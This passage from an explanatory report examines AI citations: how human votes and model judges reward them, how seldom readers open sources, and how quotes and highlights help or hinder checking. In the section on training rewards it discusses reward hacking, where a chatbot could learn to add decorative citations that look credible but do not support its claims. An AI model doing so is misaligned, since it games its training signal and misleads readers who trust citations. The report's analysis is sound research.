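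No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others constant, so their separate effects are unknown. Researchers could show the same cited answers to specialists and non-specialists, with and without the source passages, to measure how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from easy access to the evidence.

### More sources, fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations from their variety, which they measured as

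variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with four citations to four different papers scores 2. If three citations go to one paper and one to another, it scores 0.81, and if all four go to the same paper, it scores 0.

An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 3.5 points. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points.

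This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect in the same collection of votes. But Hou and colleagues also accounted for variety, length and how much of the content was unique to each answer. If variety stays the same, extra citations will often repeat sources the answer already cites, so the result is better evidence against repeating sources than against citing another useful one.

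The pattern also appeared in ResearchQA, a smaller collection in which people with doctoral-level expertise compared answers from two models. Variety raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 11.7 points, while having more citations lowered it by 6.5. Citation numbers that didn't match the reference list lowered it by 10.1 points. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 169 comparisons.

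### How votes become training rewards

Developers can use votes like these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They adjust it until the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores higher, as OpenAI did with WebGPT. Hou and colleagues explain that people who collect votes often let the voters decide what makes an answer good. The reward model has to infer the value of a citation from the voters' choices.

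Suppose a developer trains a reward model only on votes like those in Search Arena. A chatbot writes that the Carrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, but it hasn't found a page with the date. If the reward model has learned the pattern in the votes, citing an irrelevant page will earn almost as much reward as citing one that gives the date, and it takes less work. The chatbot could then learn to add decorative citations, which make a sentence look credible without helping a reader verify it. Votes like those in SciArena would discourage this, because citations that didn't support the text made an answer less likely to win.

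These studies show that the incentive can exist, but none trained a chatbot on the votes to see what would happen. Some related evidence appears in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey that describes research in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so that people accepted wrong answers more often. Researchers call this kind of problem reward hacking: a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. That finding concerns answers in general, and persuasive wording could produce it without any citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of post-training and citation cues, addresses citations directly.

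Word matching or sources lost between agents can also cause decorative citations, so finding many bad citations in a commercial product doesn't show that votes caused them. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one on votes alone and one on votes combined with a check that the sources support the claims, and compare their citations. Miroyan and colleagues suggest a similar combination for scoring answers.

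### When models do the voting

Developers often use model judges instead of human voters to choose the better answer. Hou and colleagues gave four such judges the same SciArena comparisons, showing them the answers but not the cited papers. One of the judges, Skywork, had been trained specifically as a reward model. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

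| Judge | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | Not significant |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | Not significant | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | Not significant | +9.4 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | Not significant |

All four judges gave more weight to variety than people did. Skywork also penalised the number of citations far more heavily. Training a chatbot with Skywork's scores would encourage it to cite less often, while training it with Gemma's would give it little incentive to change the number. The effect of a reward model on the number of citations therefore depends on which one a developer chooses.

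The judges could reward variety without checking whether the sources supported any claims. On ResearchQA, human experts significantly penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, but none of the judges did.

Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer's text unchanged. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. Every judge reacted more strongly to random wrong years in the past than to years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses among the references had the smallest effect, 2 to 4 points, and was significant for only two of the judges. That change could be the most harmful to a reader, because the titles still look right but the links lead to the wrong papers.

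Choosing a stronger judge may not solve the problem. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the best model judge, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' votes 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate sample, two experts from similar fields agreed 82% of the time. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents. They also suggest giving human voters clear criteria for judging citations and tools that show the key passages.

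## Whether readers check citations and what they gain by it

A citation can expose a false claim only if somebody opens the source. Browsing records show how often people open sources in ordinary use, and experiments give some idea of whether doing so leads them to better answers.

### How often people open a cited source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing in March 2025 of 900 American adults who had let the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, track their devices. They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

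The method could have missed some clicks. The researchers repeated the searches in April, when Google might have written a different overview with different sources, and they recorded only the first three sources. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 88% of the overviews cited three or more. Someone who expanded the list and opened the fifth source would usually have counted as leaving Google for another site. The method could also have counted too many clicks, because the same report says that a click on a link that appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results counted as a click on the overview. Even if the study missed four out of five clicks, the true rate would be only 5%.

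Some people skip the overview, so the 1% is not the share of overview readers who check. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (*A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 2026), 60% of adults said they ever read AI summaries. Page design also matters, because on a phone an overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

Chapekis and colleagues compared different searches, so they could not show that overviews caused people to click less. Agarwal and Sen tested this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) by hiding AI Overviews for two weeks from about half of 770 Chrome users, chosen at random. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. That is a 38% reduction, or 39.8% in a later analysis they described in ProMarket. They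 counted unpaid clicks from anywhere on the results page, so any visits through the overview's own citations did not make up for the visits lost.

Readers opened cited articles much more often on a newspaper's own website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that the *Washington Post* ran in October and November 2024 with 37,561 readers who searched its archive. Some of them saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. After 14.3% of their searches, these readers' next action was to open a cited article.

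This figure probably overstates checking. People visit a newspaper's site to read articles, so many of the clicks may not have come from doubt about the answer. The figure can also include articles that readers reached through the ordinary results, if the AI answer also cited them. Readers with AI answers opened an article, cited or not, after 46% of searches, compared with 53% for readers without them.

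People seem to leave most sources unopened even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems, without mentioning the references. These were fairly easy to reach. Besides the references in the text, six systems had a sidebar and five had a footer, and seven showed a preview or other details when the user hovered over a reference. Yet the highest rates, both on ChatGPT, were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

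Twelve students are too few to show which design works best, but the low rates of checking fit other evidence. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over citations in about a tenth of cited answers, and many of the researchers surveyed for *GHOSTCITE* admitted to pasting in references without checking them.

### Whether sources lead to better answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help people reject a model's mistakes. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, sources and contradictions all affected whether people relied on an answer. They then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people.

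Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Theta's answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

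| What Theta provided | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether its answers were right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with its right answers and less often with its wrong ones, as citations should. But adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

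Leaving out explanations is not necessarily better, because the best format depends on how often the model is right. If that share is a, the expected percentages of correct answers are:

sources only = 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

sources and explanation = 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

People would answer equally well with sources alone or with sources and explanations if the model were right about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with sources alone and 74% with both. Explanations would lead people to accept a larger share of the model's mistakes, but it would make few. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate system the same way, which the experiment did not test.

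Contradictions also make people more wary of an answer. In one explanation, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants who saw one of these answered correctly 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. However, Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

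### What opening a source adds

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened at least one source on 26% of the occasions when they had sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time.

| Sources | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Provided, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Provided, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

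People who opened a source did better, especially when Theta was wrong. But they chose to open it, and careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly, so the 13-point difference can't all be credited to clicking.

Comparing everyone who had sources with everyone who had none avoids this problem, because the researchers randomly chose which answers came with sources. In this comparison, sources raised accuracy by about eight points when Theta was wrong and four when it was right. These gains are averages over all participants, including the majority who opened no sources.

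When Theta was wrong, 63% of people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer. The sources were real and relevant, and mostly accurate as far as the researchers could tell. One possible reason for the errors is how the researchers collected the sources. To get sources for a wrong answer, they asked Perplexity why that answer was correct, then kept three of the five to ten pages it listed. Those three may not have included the page that would have settled the question.

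Sources also made people more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 4.9 out of 7 without sources and 5.4 with them, although most participants in both groups answered incorrectly.

### Checking by searching again

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. Participants could check the chatbot's answers however they liked. The answers included working links, and a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited.

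Whether participants checked depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 opened web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, but whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference.

Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm style didn't change how often people checked, but they agreed with wrong answers more often when those came from the warm chatbot. The style's effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

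Participants reached only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited through the chatbot's links, so people who checked had mostly found their own sources. The search button encouraged this, but searching is also a sensible way to check, because it can show whether other sources agree with the cited page and so might reveal an error such as the tourist leaflet's misprint.

In this experiment, though, people who opened more web pages were no more accurate. The choice of questions may explain why. Yazan and colleagues looked for subjects on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so someone who checked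 there would have found the wrong answer confirmed.

Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as a way to check. But individual participants did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the people who used them may simply have been better at the task. The sample was also unusual, because most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. Checking may be less common among people who don't know someone is recording their visits.

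### Ten checks in a report of a hundred citations

Suppose that an AI-generated report on the Carrow Point lighthouse has 100 cited sentences, and the sources for 40 of them don't support what they say. A reader opens 10 citation marks at random and judges each one correctly. The expected number of failures found is

10 × 40/100 = 4

which leaves 36 unsupported sentences in the report. The reader has corrected a tenth of the problem, and the 90 unchecked sentences are no more reliable than before.

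The reader now has a good idea of the report's quality. The chance that all ten sources would support their sentences is only about 0.4%, so the reader will almost certainly find at least one unsupported sentence and can stop relying on the report. A small sample is much worse at showing that a report is sound. If only 5 of the 100 sentences lacked support, ten random checks would find none of them about 58% of the time.

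Readers could find more failures by checking the sentences most likely to be wrong, but they may not know which those are. Kim and colleagues' participants opened sources about 27% of the time when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Readers can more easily tell which errors would matter to them. Someone planning a visit to the lighthouse should check the opening hours and can ignore the height of the tower.

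In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about a minute longer on a question when they opened a source. At that rate, a reader who asked for the report to save time would spend an hour and 40 minutes checking 100 citations, and more if the pages were long or technical.

### Whether a few people can check for everyone

Low click rates matter less for a published document, because one expert's check can protect many readers. After GPTZero compared KPMG's references with their sources, others could learn that the report was unreliable without repeating the work. But a chat system usually writes a new answer for each user, and often nobody else sees it. An expert who finds an unsupported sentence in one answer does little for a person who asks the same question the next day and gets different wording and sources.

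Large audits can help by testing the system instead of a single answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and examined the citations in 2,848 responses for signs of AI-generated sources. Many readers can use an audit like this to judge how far to trust a product, but not to find which sentence in their own answer is wrong. Its results may also no longer apply once the developer changes the model. But outsiders can do this work only because the systems show their sources, so citations may benefit people who never click on one.

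Knowing that readers can check citations may also make developers more careful, since a company that expects journalists and researchers to open its links has a reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes. There is little direct evidence for this, however, and ordinary users seem to apply little pressure. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references. In Search Arena, irrelevant citations helped an answer win votes almost as much as supporting ones did.

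Auditors, publishers and business customers would therefore have to put pressure on developers, mainly over the faults they measure. Developers would have good reason to fix broken links, which are easy to count, but they could leave many unsupported sentences in place before anyone outside the company noticed.

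## Quotes and highlights that make a citation easier to check

A link to the county history website takes a reader to the right page, but the reader still has to find the line about the lighthouse, read enough around it to understand it, and compare it with the answer. A system can find the passage for the reader and show it as an exact quote, a highlight, or a list of evidence for and against the claim. The reader still has to compare the passage with the answer, and the way it is displayed can help or mislead them.

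### What a bare link leaves to the reader

In *Attribution Gradients* (2026), Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues point out that a citation number rarely shows what evidence the source contains. A reader has to open the source to find out whether it is useful. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), a survey of 203 peer reviewers, 178 named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. The reviewers mainly wanted help with finding and weighing evidence rather than fully automated checking, and 28 asked for aids such as a pop-up card or a sidebar. Chatbot users may also prefer previews, since the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them.

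Exact quotes are quick to check, but an answer made of quotes is less useful. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people evaluate seven systems, ranging from lists of extracts to freely written answers. As the writing became freer, people rated it up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. They only had to make sure that an exact quote wasn't out of context, but when text was reworded they also had to decide whether the meaning had changed. A system can avoid some of this trade-off by putting a quote beside each reworded claim.

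In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how different kinds of evidence affect readers' judgments. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person saw the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a model's explanation of the answer.

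| Evidence shown | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the share of errors people caught varied widely. Judging from the table, readers rejected about 81% of the wrong answers with the three paragraphs, 74% with the whole article and only 40% with an explanation. The explanations were unfairly persuasive because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it.

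For answers that were lists or summaries, where the evidence may be spread across an article, accuracy was lower with short passages than with the whole article. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also left out articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, so the results apply only to people who look at it.

### From a claim to a quote that fully supports it

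*Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, tested whether models can supply quotes that let a doctor or nurse check an answer on the spot. The researchers had a model write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and others asked how to discuss a treatment. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short exact quote after each claim. Every claim then went through these steps:

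1. A model identifies the sentences that state a clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether the claim has a citation.
3. Software checks whether the quote appears in the cited section.
4. A model judge sees the question, the claim and its verified quotes, and decides whether the quotes support every point.

The percentages below are shares of all the claims each model made. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found enough evidence in the same guideline sections.

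| Model | Has a citation | Has a verified quote | Fully supported by its quotes | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
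| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The three lowest-ranked models often left out citations or misquoted the guidelines. The other eleven attached a verified quote to at least 90% of their claims, but their rates of full support ranged from 33% to 78%.

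Claude Opus 5's quotes were accurate but often didn't cover the whole claim. All 1,065 quotes matched the guidelines, but of the 645 claims with a verified quote, 399 had only partial support and two had none. In one partly supported claim, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so a reader would have to search the guideline for that.

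Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences usually have more points to support, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Among claims with a verified quote, the quotes fully supported 38% of Opus 5's claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Judging by its results at each sentence length, Opus 5 would have reached about 45% with GPT-5.4's mix of short and long sentences.

### Why the figure for Opus 5 rises to 85.1%

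Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had received. The researchers took 345 of its partially supported claims, all of which added a point that the quotes didn't cover, and had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for passages supporting the whole claim. Software confirmed that the passages it copied were real. The search succeeded for 316 claims, which joined the 244 that already had full support:

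(244 + 316) / 658 = 85.1%

A reader could confirm 37.1% of the claims from the quotes on the screen, and Opus 5 could have supported an estimated 85.1% with better quotes. The higher figure is less certain because the paper reports no human check of whether the extra passages were sufficient. That figure also doesn't show that Opus 5 took the facts from those passages, since it could have learned them in training.

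Part of the shortfall occurred because the researchers asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but quotes became about 27% longer on average across the models.

These results come from software and model judges. The main judge agreed well with two human annotators, though both had co-written the paper. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 30% of Opus 5's claims with a verified quote and 64% of GPT-5.4's, so the gap between the two models doesn't depend on one judge. In two further runs, Opus 5 scored about 43% on the main measure and GPT-5.4 about 80%. No doctors or nurses used the quotes to check answers, so the study didn't measure how much time the quotes would save or how many errors they would help people find.

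### Checking automatically that a quote exists

Software can check every quote in an answer before a reader sees it. This matters because quotation marks indicate exact words, and a reader who trusts them may not open the source. Some systems can guarantee exact quotes by copying the text directly from the source, but when a model writes the quote, a program has to compare it with the original.

The simplest way for a program to check a quote is to search the source for an exact match, but this rejects many good quotes. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests how well models follow professional codes of ethics, required a model judge to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. An exact search found 62.3% of the judge's 1,343 quotes. Of the 506 it missed, 288 differed only in formatting, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 were not in the answer.

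Checks on legal quotations also need to allow for omitted text. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that a model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. This can be a fair way to quote a statute, so the project's program accepts the quote if every fragment appears word for word in the act. *Verifiable by Construction* has a similar rule for quotes with an ellipsis, which requires the fragments to appear in their original order.

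But joined fragments can reverse the meaning. Suppose a page about Carrow Point says "The tower is closed, but the garden is open to visitors." The quote "The tower is … open to visitors" would pass either test. Approximate matching has a similar weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are new, starts from the ratio

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching words and punctuation marks and T is the total number in both texts. If a quote drops "not" from "The tower is not open to visitors", six words still match and the similarity is 12/13, or 0.92. A safer program would accept differences in spacing and formatting but show the reader any missing or changed words.

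A developer must also decide what happens when a quote fails verification. If no verified quote supports a judgement that an earlier paper undermines a new one, *OpenNovelty* withdraws the judgement. *GRACE* removes the whole question from its dataset. A chat system could delete the quotation marks, but the claim would then need another source.

Clear instructions can prevent many quotation errors. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models extracted parents' concerns in the parents' own words, but the instructions did not require exact quotes. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotes matched the transcripts, compared with 97.4% in *Verifiable by Construction*, where the instructions required exact copying. The tasks also differed, and the interview test used only ten transcripts.

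A quote search can also help where model judges are weak. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed legal citations to point to the wrong page of the right case. Nine model configurations caught only 38% to 61% of these errors, apparently because the wrong page was still about the same dispute. Most of the passages contained exact quotes, so a program could have searched the cited page for those words.

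### Accurate quotes out of context

A quote can match its source word for word and still mislead. Suppose the lighthouse society's page says "An old guidebook claims that the lighthouse opened in 1869, but builders were still working on it that year." A model could write that the lighthouse opened in 1869 and quote "the lighthouse opened in 1869". A search would find the quote on the page, and a judge given only the claim and the quote, like the one in *Verifiable by Construction*, might accept the citation.

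Journalists can make the same mistake. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) studied headlines that quote a speaker in a way that changes what the speaker meant. They developed software that compares the meaning of the quote in a headline with the meaning of the quotes in the article, which a program that only matches words can't do.

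Showing the sentences around a quote would expose the guidebook error immediately, but it wouldn't help if the contrary evidence were on another page. Menick and colleagues warned in their paper on GopherCite that exact quotes can still be cherry-picked, and that a quote can make one side of a dispute look like settled fact. They suggested using additional quotes to expose misleading ones. They also noted that a short quote can't support every claim. For example, a source may have no single sentence that establishes that Carrow Point was slow to modernise.

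### When highlights make wrong answers more convincing

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested whether coloured highlights help people check answers. They had a model repeat the question with its important facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts where it used them in the answer. The highlights point to text in the question rather than to an outside source, but readers similarly have to compare the answer with the text it relies on.

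Sixty-three students judged answers to arithmetic problems and questions about short texts. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw answers either with highlights or with the highlights removed, and had up to two minutes per question.

| Display | Average time | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 54.8% |
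| Without highlights | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 72.2% |

Students who saw highlights took about 25% less time but accepted many more wrong answers. In one case, a passage described three field goals in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted only two of them and answered "two", and students accepted the answer. The highlights had drawn their attention to the field goals the model counted and away from the one it missed.

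The scoring may exaggerate the harm. If a student ran out of time, the researchers counted it as judging the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. When this happened on a wrong answer, they got credit for catching the error. The same rule would have lowered their score on right answers, where the benefit of highlights was small and could be due to chance.

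Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall because models are usually right. As with the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the benefit depends on how often the model is right. With the numbers in the table, highlights raise the overall share of correct judgements only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But they would also accept about 4.5 wrong answers in every hundred answers with highlights, compared with 2.8 without, and in medicine or law those extra errors could outweigh the benefit.

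Highlighting evidence against a claim as well as for it can reduce this risk. In *eTracer* (2026), 30 people compared sentences with a source text. When the source contradicted a sentence but the display highlighted only supporting passages, participants judged the sentence correctly 23.4% of the time. Highlighting the conflicting passages too raised this to 51.9%, so participants still misjudged almost half of the contradicted sentences. Human annotators had chosen the passages, and an automated system that missed conflicts would probably help less.

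### Unfolding the evidence in steps

Even a display with evidence on both sides can leave out how strong that evidence is. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues for showing readers how a source supports a claim, not only whether it does. Some tools already display a graded signal, such as the one described in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), which shows how closely an extracted fact matches the wording of its source and bolds the matching words. This helps a reader find the passage, but a passage can use similar wording without supporting the fact.

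*Attribution Gradients*, which Kambhamettu and colleagues first posted in 2025, gives the reader a little more evidence at each step. Clicking a cited sentence splits it into separate claims. Choosing a claim shows how many excerpts support or contradict it, and whether each describes the cited paper's own research or other work. The reader can then view the excerpts, open the paper at the highlighted passage, or expand an excerpt to see the studies it cites. The excerpts come from all the sources in the answer, because the researchers often found useful evidence in papers cited for other sentences.

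Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical students used to reading research papers, tested the design. Each had ten minutes to examine one claim with the new design and ten minutes to examine another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to passages in them. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. An outside doctoral student graded the rewritten claims without knowing which tool the writer had used. The average grade was 4.00 with the new design and 2.87 with the chatbot. Claims rewritten after using the new design were also more specific and more faithful to the evidence, though they did not include significantly more of it.

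Students were also better at recognising evidence they had seen, answering 51.3% of questions correctly with the new design and 17.3% with the chatbot. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured their design because they chose the questions from the evidence it displayed. The grades for rewritten claims are a fairer comparison. Unlike the support rates in *Verifiable by Construction*, they are also direct evidence about human understanding.

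Part of the benefit may come from showing disagreement. Of the eight students who included evidence on both sides in a rewritten claim, six did so with the new design. One student said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". The experiment tested the whole design at once, so we can't tell whether the counts, the excerpts or the links to other studies helped most.

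The design relies on a model to find and label the excerpts. A doctoral student who reviewed 113 of them agreed with all the labels for contradicting evidence but found that many excerpts labeled as supporting were only broadly relevant. The labels for original research were even less reliable. The researchers also prepared the material in advance, found some papers by hand, and describe the process as too slow for current answer engines. The excerpts come only from sources the answer cites, so contradicting evidence may exist even if the reader sees none.
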